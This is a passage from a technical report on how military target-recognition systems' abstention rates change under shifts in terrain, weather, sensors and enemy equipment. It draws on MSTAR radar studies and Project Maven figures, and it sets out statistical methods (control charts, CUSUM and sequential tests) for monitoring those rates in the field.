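An average can also hide a group for which abstention does harm. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), which Rabanser and Papernot cite, Jones and colleagues studied five collections of images and text. Abstaining on the least confident cases raised average accuracy but widened the differences between groups, and for some groups accuracy fell as abstentions increased. Jones and colleagues varied the threshold over its whole range, using the same threshold for all groups, and did not carry a threshold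 from one data set to another.

The paper explains the result by giving each answer a score equal to its confidence, with a positive sign if the answer is right and a negative sign if it is wrong. A threshold t removes all answers with scores between −t and t. The remaining answers form two tails, with confident right answers above t and confident errors below −t. Their accuracy depends on how quickly each tail shrinks as t rises.

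Suppose the signed scores of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Group A, with 90% of the cases, peaks at 1. Group B, with 10%, peaks at −0.25, perhaps because its vehicles usually appear against a background that the recognizer associates with something else. The threshold is 1.

| | Forced-choice accuracy | Accuracy of declarations | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
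| Group A | 84% | 96% | 48% |
| Group B | 40% | 32% | 67% |
| Both | 80% | 91% | 50% |

In group B, more of the curve lies on the wrong side of zero, so cutting out the middle removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric curves that meet a condition on the left tail, as bell curves do, raising the threshold steadily helps groups whose forced-choice accuracy is above 50% and steadily hurts groups below 50%. When they trained networks to have similar forced-choice accuracy on every group, abstention helped every group.

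A change in the mix of groups, as in theater A, does more harm when abstention hurts one of the groups. If group B grows from 10% of the cases to 50%, selective error rises from 9% to 29%, but the abstention rate rises only from 50% to 57%.

### What happens when the threshold stays fixed

The clearest counts of abstentions come from conformal prediction, a method that returns every label whose score passes a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold on test data so that the set of returned labels contains the true class at a chosen rate. If no label passes, the set is empty, which amounts to an abstention. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) sets thresholds on clean ImageNet images and applies them to corrupted ones. The last column of the table follows from the two before it, since an empty set cannot contain the true class.

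| Corruption | Severity (of 5) | Empty sets | Sets with the true class | Non-empty sets without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 6% | 84% | 10% |
| Brightness | 5 | 10% | 75% | 17% |
| Contrast | 3 | 17% | 60% | 28% |
| Blur from poor focus | 3 | 27% | 50% | 32% |
| Contrast | 5 | 76% | 5% | 78% |

At the same nominal severity, the abstention rate ranges from 6% for brightness to 27% for blur, a difference that is hidden when researchers pool the corruptions. Abstention also doesn't rise enough to offset the damage. Under the most severe contrast change, the system declines three-quarters of the images, yet most of its remaining answers omit the true class. Each answer is a set that may hold several labels, so the last column isn't exactly selective error, but a system that picked one label from each set could not have a lower error rate than the column shows.

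How a recognizer's uncertainty appears in its output depends on the decision rule as well as on the image. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tests a rule that keeps adding labels until their combined probability reaches a threshold, so uncertainty produces longer lists instead of abstentions. Under the heaviest noise, the average list grew to between 146 and 271 classes, depending on the model. The lists also omitted the true class more often. For one model, the share of lists containing the true class fell from 89% at the lowest severity to 70% at the highest, averaged over three types of corruption. A crew that counted only empty answers would have missed most of these changes.

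Abstention can also rise with no visible change in error. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cuts the frames a model receives from each video from 18 to 6 and keeps the same threshold. At one setting, abstention rose from 12% to 21%, while selective error went from 17.9% to 18.2%. At a stricter setting, which aimed for 10% error, abstention rose from 36% to 46%, again with similar error. These figures are based on about 300 questions, too few to rule out a change in error of several points. The paper considers the rise in abstention too small for a model that lost two-thirds of its evidence.

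*Selective Surgical Action-Center Localization* (2026) concerns software that marks where the action is in a surgical image. Thresholds set to accept 80% of cases in the development data were applied unchanged to images from new sources. Coverage, the share of cases accepted, stayed close to 80% on average but varied widely between individual sources. Part of the change may have come from the software, because the final scoring model was fitted to more data than the versions used to set the thresholds. As the paper notes, a stored threshold depends on the scale of the scores as well as their ranking, and the change in sources or the change in model could have shifted that scale.

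Some variation in coverage is unavoidable even without a shift. According to Rabanser and Papernot, when engineers choose a threshold on m cases to give coverage c, the actual coverage typically misses the target by on the order of √(c(1 − c) ÷ m). For 80% coverage and 1,000 cases, that is about 1.3 percentage points. Sampling noise of that size is far too small to explain the differences between the corruptions in the table above.

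Engineers can avoid a drifting abstention rate by fixing coverage instead of the threshold. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) tests this on models that detect shadow pixels in overhead images of cities, evaluating each model on a city left out of its training. The method ranks the pixels within each image by confidence and keeps a set share of them, so a system that keeps the top 70% abstains on 30% in every city, however inaccurate it is there. In 59 of 63 test cases, keeping few enough pixels brought the error down to the level of a model trained on the test city. The four failures were all in Phoenix, the city least like the others. Determining which cities needed lower coverage, and how much lower, required labels from those cities.

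## How do terrain, weather, sensors and enemy equipment change abstention?

A change in the field can lower a recognizer's scores or leave them high on the wrong answer, depending largely on whether it removes evidence about the target or supplies misleading evidence. Suppose a network receives a clear image of a tank, and its outputs before softmax are 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for armored personnel carrier. The top softmax score is 0.94. If dust halves the outputs, the top score falls to 0.74, and a system with a threshold of 0.85 abstains. If a tarpaulin and a load of crates make the tank look like a truck, the outputs for tank and truck might change places. The top score is then 0.94 again, and the system declares a truck.

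Few published tests of military recognizers count abstentions. Most report forced-choice accuracy, or a "success rate" that may mean the same thing. An engineer can't tell from such a figure how often the system would abstain at its old threshold, but can work out how often it would have to. If forced-choice accuracy is a and the limit on selective error is r, then

coverage ≤ a ÷ (1 − r)

because right answers must make up at least 1 − r of the declarations, and there are only a of them to go round. For a limit of 2%:

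| Forced-choice accuracy | Lowest abstention rate that could meet the limit |
|---|---|
| 70% | 29% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 30% | 69% |
| 25% | 74% |

These rates assume a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. A real system would therefore have to abstain more often, but the old threshold doesn't ensure that it will.

### Standard and extended operating conditions

The most systematic evidence comes from radar, mainly from MSTAR, a US development program of the 1990s whose public images became the field's usual test collection. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list the 14 vehicles that most studies use, which are of ten types: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2 wheeled armored vehicles, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. There are three BMP-2s and three T-72s, with different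 serial numbers, and one of each other type. The radar imaged them from all sides at a resolution of about 0.3 m.

In the standard test, researchers train a recognizer on images taken at a depression angle of 17°, meaning that the radar points down 17° from the horizontal, and test it on images taken at 15°. With all 14 vehicles, there are 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images. In the most common versions of the test, the training images show the same individual vehicles as the test images, from almost the same angle, so a baseline rate measured this way is close to the best a designer could hope for.

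Extended operating conditions depart further from the training images. The most common tests are:

| Test | What changes |
|---|---|
| Depression angle | 30° or 45° instead of 15°, with three vehicle types |
| Version | BMP-2s and T-72s with serial numbers absent from training |
| Noise | Artificial noise, from a tenth of the signal's power to ten times it |
| Occlusion | 10% to 50% of the target hidden artificially |
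| Resolution | Reduced in steps from 0.3 m to 0.7 m |

None of these tests varies the weather or moves the vehicles to different ground. The angle test also has fewer possible answers than the standard one. Random guessing would be right a third of the time with three types and a tenth with ten, so a recognizer can lose much of its skill on the angle test while its accuracy falls only a little. Comparing results between papers is harder still, because they use more than 17 kinds of standard test and more than 33 kinds of extended test, by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's count.

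*MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) draws on three years of independent evaluations from the original program to discuss the choice of test conditions and the exact definitions of performance measures. It also describes extensibility, which is roughly how well a recognizer performs beyond the conditions it was built for. Studies with the public images lack the independence that Ross and Mossing considered critical, because every researcher can see the test set in advance.

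Later work on MSTAR mostly reports recognition and rejection separately. *Discriminative Models for Robust Image Classification* (Srinivas, 2013), for example, tabulates which vehicles five recognizers confused under one standard and two extended conditions, but plots outlier rejection as curves of detections against false alarms. Like the curves for everyday photographs, these don't show how results at a single threshold change with the conditions.

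### Terrain and concealment

The image a recognizer receives includes the ground around the vehicle. In an ordinary photograph, the background determines how clearly the vehicle's outline stands out. In a radar image, grass, gravel and trees reflect the signal differently, so each surrounds the vehicle with a different texture. Moving the same tank from a gravel range to a wet meadow therefore changes much of the image.

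A recognizer can also use the background to identify a vehicle. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf point out that the backgrounds in MSTAR are so strongly correlated that a recognizer can achieve high recognition rates even with the target removed from the image. On new ground, that clue is missing, so scores should fall and the system should abstain more often. Worse, if the new ground resembles the background of a different vehicle, the system could declare that vehicle with a high score. Researchers try to prevent this by cropping the image around the target, but crop sizes vary, and the larger crops still contain ground.

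Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon (GZERO Media, 2026), became much less accurate on new terrain. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book *Project Maven* by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

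The review doesn't define success or mention a threshold. If the figures are forced-choice accuracies, a selective error of 2% would require abstaining on at least 29% of cases in Afghanistan and at least 69% in the Philippines. If the system had abstained on only 29% of cases in the Philippines, at least 58% of its declarations would have been wrong. The actual abstention rate can't be determined from these figures. If "success" includes finding the person, some of the loss occurred before the classifier had anything to abstain on.

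Concealment often works at that earlier stage. A net breaks up a vehicle's outline, and foliage hides parts of it. The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Report on Automatic Target Recognition* concluded that no single sensor could robustly detect all classes of targets through camouflage and the deceptive elements of clutter (the natural and man-made objects around a target). Good camouflage can therefore keep vehicles from becoming candidates, which reduces the number of targets found without raising the abstention rate.

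Suppose there are 10,000 vehicles, 4,000 in clear view and 6,000 under nets or trees, the same mix as in theater A. The prescreener finds all the clear ones but only 1,000 of the hidden ones. The classifier then receives 5,000 candidates, of which 80% are clear, just as on the range. If the classifier performs as before on each kind of view, it abstains on 20% of candidates and has a selective error of 2%. Both rates match the baseline, although the system has missed half of the vehicles.

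Something similar may be happening in Ukraine. In a 2026 Air Force Times article, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were still camouflaged. His figure is a manufacturer's estimate, not a measurement, and he didn't separate targets that the software overlooked from targets that it found but could not identify. Overlooked targets might not change the abstention rate, while targets found but not identified should raise it.

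Matviyuk considered automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where targets are not camouflaged. A drone's coverage could therefore differ greatly depending on whether the enemy is attacking or dug in, even over the same fields in the same week.

When a partly hidden vehicle does reach the classifier, some of its distinguishing features are missing. Scores should usually fall and abstention should rise, but in the baseline example, 11% of the remaining declarations for obscured views are still wrong. The MSTAR occlusion tests approximate partial concealment by hiding part of the target. Real foliage also adds its own reflections, which may resemble parts of another vehicle, so the tests could understate the risk of confident errors.

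### Snow, rain, dust and heat

Weather affects each type of sensor through a different physical process. In visible light, dust, fog and rain scatter light, which lowers contrast and blurs detail. In the ImageNet experiments with a fixed threshold, a severe loss of contrast raised abstention sharply, yet most of the answers the model did give omitted the true class. Those experiments used digitally corrupted everyday photographs, but they suggest that heavy dust would raise abstention without bringing the error back down to its baseline.

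An infrared camera records radiated heat, so a vehicle stands out when its temperature differs from that of the ground. A parked tank and the soil beside it warm and cool at different speeds, and their temperatures can cross at some point in the morning and evening. The tank's outline then fades, even though the air is clear. Hot ground can hide a warm vehicle in the same way. A running engine adds a bright patch to the image. If the test images showed only vehicles that had just driven into position, a column parked overnight looks different in infrared from anything in the test, and the abstention rate may vary with the time of day.

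Radar avoids much of this because it supplies its own illumination and works through cloud and darkness, which Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf call a decisive advantage in military operations. But bad weather can still change the radar image. Water changes how strongly soil reflects the signal, and snow changes the surface around a vehicle and can cover parts of the vehicle. The usual MSTAR tests don't vary the weather, so they don't directly measure how it affects a radar recognizer's abstentions.

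Snow can make vehicles easier to detect but harder to identify. A dark vehicle contrasts more with snow than with mud, so a prescreener using visible light may find it more easily. But snow on the hull and turret hides the edges that help distinguish a T-72 from a T-62. The classifier would then receive more vehicles, with less information about each, and both changes should raise the abstention rate.

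A 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven gives the best-known figures on snow. Human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and Maven's accuracy fell to about 30% in snow. Air Force Times repeats the figures as Pentagon data, but puts the lowest one below 30% and attributes it to adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Other accounts of the Bloomberg report say the comparison concerned tanks. *Point, click, destroy* also says the algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine, but gives no number.

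When accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, the share of cases that an ideal system could answer at a given error limit would also halve. This doesn't show that Maven abstained more often in snow, because Air Force Times gives no abstention rate or threshold. It also doesn't say how many images were in the test. The human score of 84% doesn't show how well people would do on the cases that the software passed to them, which would presumably be harder than average. Analysts may also be less accurate in snow.

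If the low figure reflects a shortage of winter images in training, a new set of snow images might help, but producing one is expensive. According to *Point, click, destroy*, training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images.

### Viewing angle, resolution and replacement sensors

Flat images of the same vehicle from two angles can have little in common. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf rate visible, infrared and radar images alike as sensitive to the target's pose, which is why a recognizer needs examples from many directions. In radar, a vehicle also casts a shadow where the beam doesn't reach, and its length depends on the depression angle. On flat ground, the shadow is as long as the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the angle. For a tank 2.2 m high:

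| Depression angle | Length of shadow |
|---|---|
| 15° | 8.2 m |
| 17° | 7.2 m |
| 30° | 3.8 m |
| 45° | 2.2 m |

The shadow is a metre longer at the standard test angle of 15° than at the training angle of 17°, but at 45° it is less than a third of its training length. The bright parts of the image also change, because radar reflections are strongest where a surface or corner sends the signal straight back, and different surfaces do this at a steeper angle. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) illustrate these effects with synthetic images in their tutorial *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, and argue that the changes can be profound enough to require algorithms that explicitly predict them.

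A 2023 experiment on MSTAR did count rejections. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR*, treated six of the ten vehicle types as known and the rest as unknown. In training, their network repeatedly practised on four of the six known types while treating the other two as strangers. It learned both to name a vehicle and to estimate the chance that the vehicle belonged to no known type. Rejecting a vehicle as unknown is a form of abstention. With 100 training images per type, the results were:

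| Test | Known vehicles rejected | Unknown vehicles accepted | Accuracy on known types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.1% | 0.4% | 98.5% |
| Different depression angle | 3.0% | 8.0% | 89.1% |
| Different versions | 5.4% | 0.9% | 98.3% |

The change of angle made the network reject slightly more of the vehicles it knew and accept twenty times as many of those it did not. These effects push the total abstention rate in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 candidates are of unknown types, and suppose the accuracy figures hold for the known vehicles that the network accepts. The three tests would then imply:

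| Test | Abstention rate | Unknown vehicles declared | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.9% | 4 | 1.6% |
| Different depression angle | 11.9% | 80 | 11.7% |
| Different versions | 14.7% | 9 | 1.8% |

With this mix, the new angle doesn't change the abstention rate but raises the selective error about sevenfold. In most of the additional errors, the system gives a known vehicle the wrong name. The new versions affect error much less, but they are the only change that would shift the abstention rate enough for a crew to notice.

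The mix of one unknown vehicle in ten is an assumption, and the measured results come from few vehicles. The 8.0% corresponds to 23 of 288 images, which is the number MSTAR has of a single 2S1 or ZSU-23-4 at 30°, so the angle test probably used only one unknown vehicle. A different one might have been easier or harder to reject. Still, adding training images from the original angle helped little at the new angle. Going from 20 to 100 images per type reduced the acceptance of unknown vehicles from 7.6% to 0.4% in the standard test, but only from 11.5% to 8.0% at the new angle.

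Lower resolution has a more predictable effect. At 0.3 m, a tank 7 m long and 3.6 m wide covers about 280 resolution cells, the smallest areas the radar can tell apart. At 0.7 m, it covers about 51. Reflections from a turret and a fuel drum merge into one bright spot, and different vehicle types look more alike. A recognizer whose scores reflect that similarity would abstain more often. Noise from a weak signal or enemy jamming should mostly increase abstention too, although chance patterns in heavy noise can resemble a target.

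A replacement sensor can change the scores without changing the quality of the images. Suppose a new camera doubles every image's brightness values, and the network's outputs double too. Outputs of 2, 1 and 0 give a top score of 0.67, while outputs of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.87. With a threshold of 0.85, the system abstains with the old camera but declares a label with the new one, even though the top label and its chance of being wrong are the same. Many systems standardize brightness before recognition, which would prevent this error but would not correct for changes in noise, sharpness or radar frequency. The 2026 version of *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* still describes deployment in real operational environments as challenging, and lists generalization across radar frequencies and resolutions among its requirements. Its four criteria for an effective system are accuracy,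 generalization, robustness and efficiency, and do not include whether the system abstains when it should.

A change in both sensor and viewing angle caused a widely quoted failure of a military recognizer. In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first used data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time.

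He was more worried about its confidence. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said. The remark has at least two possible meanings, and they imply different things about abstention:

- The program may have been confident about 90% of its answers. A threshold at that level of confidence would have given a coverage of 90%, and at least 72% of the declarations would have been wrong, even if every right answer was among them.
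- The average score may have been 0.90. In that case, at least a third of the answers must have scored 0.85 or more, because otherwise the average would have been lower. With a threshold of 0.85, at least a quarter of the declarations would have been wrong.

Under either meaning, a fixed threshold would have let many errors through. The second meaning gives a weaker result because it allows for an abstention rate of up to two-thirds. Both minimums assume the best possible ranking, and Simpson reports nothing to suggest that the program had one.

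Defense One doesn't name the model or say how many images the test used, what the accuracy was at the original angle, or whether the program had a threshold. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from the account which change made the program perform worse. The type of missile is also uncertain, since HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls it surface-to-air. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test of experimental software, not its use in operations.

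Simpson blamed the training data. According to Defense One, that fault is hard to avoid because the military may have a great deal of imagery from one kind of sensor or viewpoint and very little from any other. Researchers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images, which could supply the missing angles. But a threshold set on synthetic images would be as uncertain in the field as one set on a test range.

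### New variants, added armor, damage and decoys

An enemy can change how a vehicle appears to sensors without changing its type. Much of a vehicle's radar image consists of bright spots from corners and flat plates. Fuel drums and boxes of add-on armor create new corners, and rotating the turret moves existing ones. A cage or a row of sandbags changes the vehicle's outline in visible light and may cover a hot engine deck in infrared.

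How an altered vehicle affects abstention probably depends on what it now resembles. If it looks like nothing in the training data, a good confidence score should fall. That may explain why Wang and colleagues' network rejected 5.4% of known vehicles in the version test, up from 2.1%, while its accuracy on known types hardly changed. But the test covers only a few versions that already existed when the program collected its data, so armor welded on in the field may not have such a mild effect. If the additions give one vehicle the outline of another, its score may not fall at all.

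Some Air Force researchers have treated these cases separately. Turnbaugh (2009), in *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, combined recognizers that take input from two sensors and gave the system two ways to withhold a name. It can return a non-declaration, which suits a vehicle that resembles two known types, or it can detect that a target is outside the library of vehicles on which the recognizer was trained. He tested the system under normal and extended conditions with radar data collected at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Snow on a familiar tank would be more likely to cause the first kind of abstention and a new vehicle the second, although heavy add-on armor could also put a known tank outside the library.

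How well a system rejects new types varies greatly with the method. In another MSTAR test, Wang and colleagues treated only the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as known and the other seven types as unknown, and compared their network with five earlier methods. The weakest rejected 25% of the known vehicles and still accepted 21% of the unknown ones. Their own network rejected 0.3% and accepted 0.4%. They tested all six methods on the same kinds of images under the standard condition, and the difference between methods was greater than the effect of any change in conditions they measured. One recognizer's abstention rate is therefore a poor guide to how another will respond to new enemy equipment.

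When a vehicle is damaged in battle, it isn't always clear which answer is right. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven's algorithms had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A tank without its turret has lost its gun and much of its usual outline, so a recognizer may abstain or label it as another type of vehicle. If it declares a tank, a tester who scores by vehicle type would count the answer as right, but a commander looking for tanks that can still fight would count it as wrong. The same declarations could therefore give a low or high selective error among damaged vehicles, depending on the scoring rule. Adding a class for wrecks would settle the scoring, but it would require retraining with enough labelled images of wrecks.

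Decoys are designed to produce confident errors. A crude decoy may cause an abstention because it looks unlike any real vehicle. A good one reproduces the features that the recognizer relies on and scores as high as the real vehicle would, so it can add wrong declarations without changing the abstention rate, like the new vehicle in theater B. The unknown vehicles in MSTAR are a poor stand-in for decoys because they weren't designed to pass for other vehicles. MSTAR also includes one object that isn't a vehicle, a stationary test target called SLICY, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf note that most studies leave it out.

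A second type of sensor can make a decoy harder to build. An inflatable tank may look real to a camera but lack the metal corners that show up on radar or the heat of a recently used engine. A system that abstained whenever its sensors disagreed would pass many decoys to a person. It would also abstain more often on real tanks under nets or with cold engines, which can cause the same disagreement.

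## How can abstention rates be monitored in the field?

A crew's logged abstention rate varies by chance from day to day even if conditions match the test, so the crew needs a rule for deciding when a difference from the baseline is large enough to act on. Factories have the same problem with defect rates and hospitals with complication rates, and crews can use their methods. Selective error can change greatly even when the abstention rate is stable, as in theater B. Because abstention works less well under distribution shift, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) recommends pairing it with better ranking or a shift detector.

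### Control limits

The simplest rule is to count abstentions in windows of n candidates and compare each window's rate with two limits:

p ± 3 · √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the baseline rate, and the square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a window. With a baseline of 20% and 200 candidates, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points and the limits are 11.5% and 28.5%. If the candidates are independent and nothing has changed, roughly one window in 300 falls outside these limits.

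*P Chart*, a University of Minnesota Morris guide to these charts, distinguishes limits based on a standard set in advance from limits based on incoming data. A crew should use the rate from the test as its standard. If a crew in theater A instead calculated p from its first weeks there, it would center the chart on 40% and treat that rate as normal.

A window of 200 is enough to detect a change as large as the one in theater A, where almost every window would cross the upper limit. It is poor at detecting small changes. If the true rate rose to 25%, only about one window in seven would cross the limit. To have a 90% chance of crossing it in a single window, the crew would need

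n = ((3 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

where p₀ is the baseline and p₁ is the new rate. For a baseline of 20%:

| New abstention rate | Independent candidates needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 84 |
| 30% | 320 |
| 25% | 1,230 |
| 22% | 7,500 |

The last row matches the version of theater B in which the system declares 60% of the new vehicles. Selective error there is 9.5%, but the crew would need thousands of candidates to confirm that the abstention rate had changed.

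### Repeated frames of the same vehicle

These figures assume independent candidates, and video from a drone seldom provides them. If a truck is under a tree in one frame, it is probably under the tree in the next nine, and the system will probably abstain on all ten. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by

1 + (f − 1) · ρ

where f is the number of frames per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between the decisions on two frames of the same vehicle. With ten frames per vehicle and a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 8.2, so 200 frames are worth only about 24 independent candidates. The standard error rises to 8.1 points and the upper limit to 44%. A window showing theater A's 40% would pass unnoticed. Because the rate varies between windows, about a third of the windows in theater A would still cross the limit, but the first alarm could easily take several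 windows. The lower limit would be below zero, so even a fall to no abstentions at all would not cross it.

The sample sizes grow by the same factor:

| New abstention rate | Frames needed | Vehicles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 685 | 69 |
| 30% | 2,600 | 260 |
| 25% | 10,100 | 1,010 |
| 22% | 61,000 | 6,100 |

If the crew kept the limit at 28.5% instead of applying the correction, about one window in seven would exceed it even when nothing was wrong, and people would soon stop paying attention to the alarm.

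Engineers can estimate the correlation from the log by checking how often the system abstains on both frames in a pair showing the same vehicle. At a baseline of 20%, this happens for 4% of pairs if the frames are independent and for about 17% if the correlation is 0.8. It is easier to count each vehicle once, for example by using only the frame with the highest score. This loses little information, because ten frames at this correlation provide about as much as 1.2 independent ones. The engineers must then recalculate the baseline by the same rule, because a system that gets ten attempts at each vehicle will abstain on a smaller share of vehicles than of frames.

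Even when engineers count vehicles, the results are still partly dependent, because fog affects every vehicle in a valley on the same morning. Twenty vehicles in one fog bank may carry little more information about the theater than one. Engineers can allow for this by measuring how much the abstention rate varied from day to day when nothing important changed, and basing the limits on that variation.

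The baseline has the same weakness. If it comes from the equivalent of m independent candidates, the standard error of the difference between field and baseline is

√(p(1 − p) · (1 ÷ n + 1 ÷ m))

With m = 10,000, this hardly changes the limits. But suppose the 10,000 test candidates were 250 frames of each of 40 vehicles, again with a correlation of 0.8. They would be worth about 50 independent candidates, and the upper limit for 200 independent field candidates would be 39% instead of 28.5%. Collecting more field data couldn't fix this, because most of the uncertainty would come from the test.

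### Cumulative sums

A chart with separate windows discards information, because five windows in a row at 26% are strong evidence of a change even though none of them crosses the limit. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart carries the evidence forward. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, which concerns the monitoring of surgeons, gives the standard form for a yes-or-no outcome. Applied to abstention, it works like this:

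1. Choose the baseline rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that would be worth detecting.
2. Start a running total at zero.
3. After each abstention, add ln(p₁ ÷ p₀). After each declaration, add ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)), which is negative.
4. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a level h.

To detect a rise in the abstention rate from 20% to 25%, each abstention adds 0.223 to the running total and each declaration subtracts 0.065. The total falls by an average of 0.007 per candidate at the baseline rate, so it stays near zero, but it rises by about the same amount per candidate at 25%.

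The alarm level h determines the trade between delay and false alarms. A standard approximation gives:

| Alarm level h | Candidates between false alarms | Candidates to detect a rise to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,500 | 290 |
| 4 | 7,700 | 420 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 550 |
| 6.3 | 83,000 | 730 |

These figures are all averages for independent candidates. False alarms are about 33 times rarer in the last row than in the first, while the delay is only two and a half times longer, which is a good trade for a crew that can wait. The upper limit of the chart with windows of 200 gives false alarms about as rarely as the last row, but it takes about 1,400 candidates on average to detect the same rise, almost twice as many as the last row.

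Hospital data show a larger difference. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated charts of how often doctors ordered unnecessary bone scans. The chart with separate windows took an average of 23.0 quarters to detect a change, compared with 6.7 for a CUSUM like the one above and 5.5 for a moving average that gave recent results more weight. The gap would be narrower for a large, sudden change, which a single window can detect.

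A CUSUM with p₁ set to 40% detects a rise to that rate quickly, but if the rate rises only to 25%, its total still drifts downward and it may go a very long time without an alarm. The chart designed for 25% would detect theater A's 40% after about 120 candidates, so it is the safer choice if a crew runs only one chart.

Repeated frames distort this total even more than they distort windows. Ten abstentions on one vehicle add 2.2, so three such vehicles in a row would set off the alarm even if it were set at 6.3. The crew should therefore count each vehicle only once.

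Some detectors also begin to monitor cases more closely at a warning level below the alarm level, according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), which analyzes methods for detecting change in data streams. A crew could use a warning to start saving more images for later identification, so that it would already have begun collecting a labelled sample if the alarm followed.

### Sequential tests

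A CUSUM chart that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, because its design controls only the average time between false alarms. For a system that stays in a theater for years, engineers may prefer to limit the chance of ever raising one. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) build such a test by imagining a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

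In a simplified version for abstentions, the gambler starts with 1 unit of money, which the test multiplies by 1.25 after each abstention and by 0.9375 after each declaration. At an abstention rate of 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.9375 = 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality shows that a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. A test that raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs.

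The logarithms of these two multipliers are 0.223 and −0.065, the same numbers that the CUSUM adds and subtracts. The only difference is that the CUSUM resets its total to zero whenever it would go negative, which is like topping up the gambler's stake to 1 whenever it drops below 1. With enough top-ups, the gambler eventually reaches any target, even when the bets are fair.

Without the gifts, the test reacts slowly after a long quiet period. Over 4,000 candidates at the baseline rate, the gambler loses almost everything and must win it back after the change before the alarm can sound. Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the initial unit among many gamblers, one of whom starts betting at each new observation. The others keep their money until their turn, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The shares still add up to 1, which preserves the limit on false alarms.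 With the same multipliers, the approximate number of candidates needed to detect a rise to 25% would be:

| Candidates before the rise | One gambler | A new gambler at each observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 410 | 540 |
| 4,000 | 4,200 | 2,150 |
| 40,000 | 38,000 | 2,500 |

The last column includes only the winnings of the gambler who starts at the right moment, so it is somewhat too high. Even so, a CUSUM with an alarm level of 6.3 would probably be faster in the last two rows. Liu and colleagues prove that some slowing is unavoidable for any test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, because such a test must require stronger evidence as time passes.

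Their actual test also learns how much to bet, and it ranks the recognizer's uncertainty about each image against a fixed reference sample instead of counting abstentions. They tried it on clean ImageNet photographs followed by severely corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the change, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier test of the same type. The guarantee assumes independent observations, so it would not hold for ten frames of the same vehicle.

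*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also ranks each observation against a fixed reference sample. Older tests added new observations to the reference sample, so after a change the altered cases gradually came to look normal. Keeping the sample fixed prevents this, but the ranks then depend on one another because they all use the same sample. The paper restores the limit on false alarms by calculating the exact probabilities of the next rank given the earlier ones.

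Only some changes call for action. *WATCH* (2025) describes a test that adjusts itself to mild changes in the mix of inputs and raises an alarm for more harmful ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) and *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describe ways to test whether the error rate itself has become too high. The error rate is closer to what a commander wants to know, but testing it requires some information about which answers were right.

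### The coverage-based detector

Bar-Shalom and colleagues developed a detector that compares coverage with a baseline at several thresholds at once. The recognition system uses only one of these thresholds to decide when to abstain, and the others are only for monitoring.

Before deployment, the detector needs a reference sample of images from the test distribution, without labels. Preparing it takes four steps:

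1. Choose ten target coverages, spread evenly from 10% to just under 100%.
2. For each target, search the reference sample for a threshold whose coverage is close to it. The search repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure for errors.
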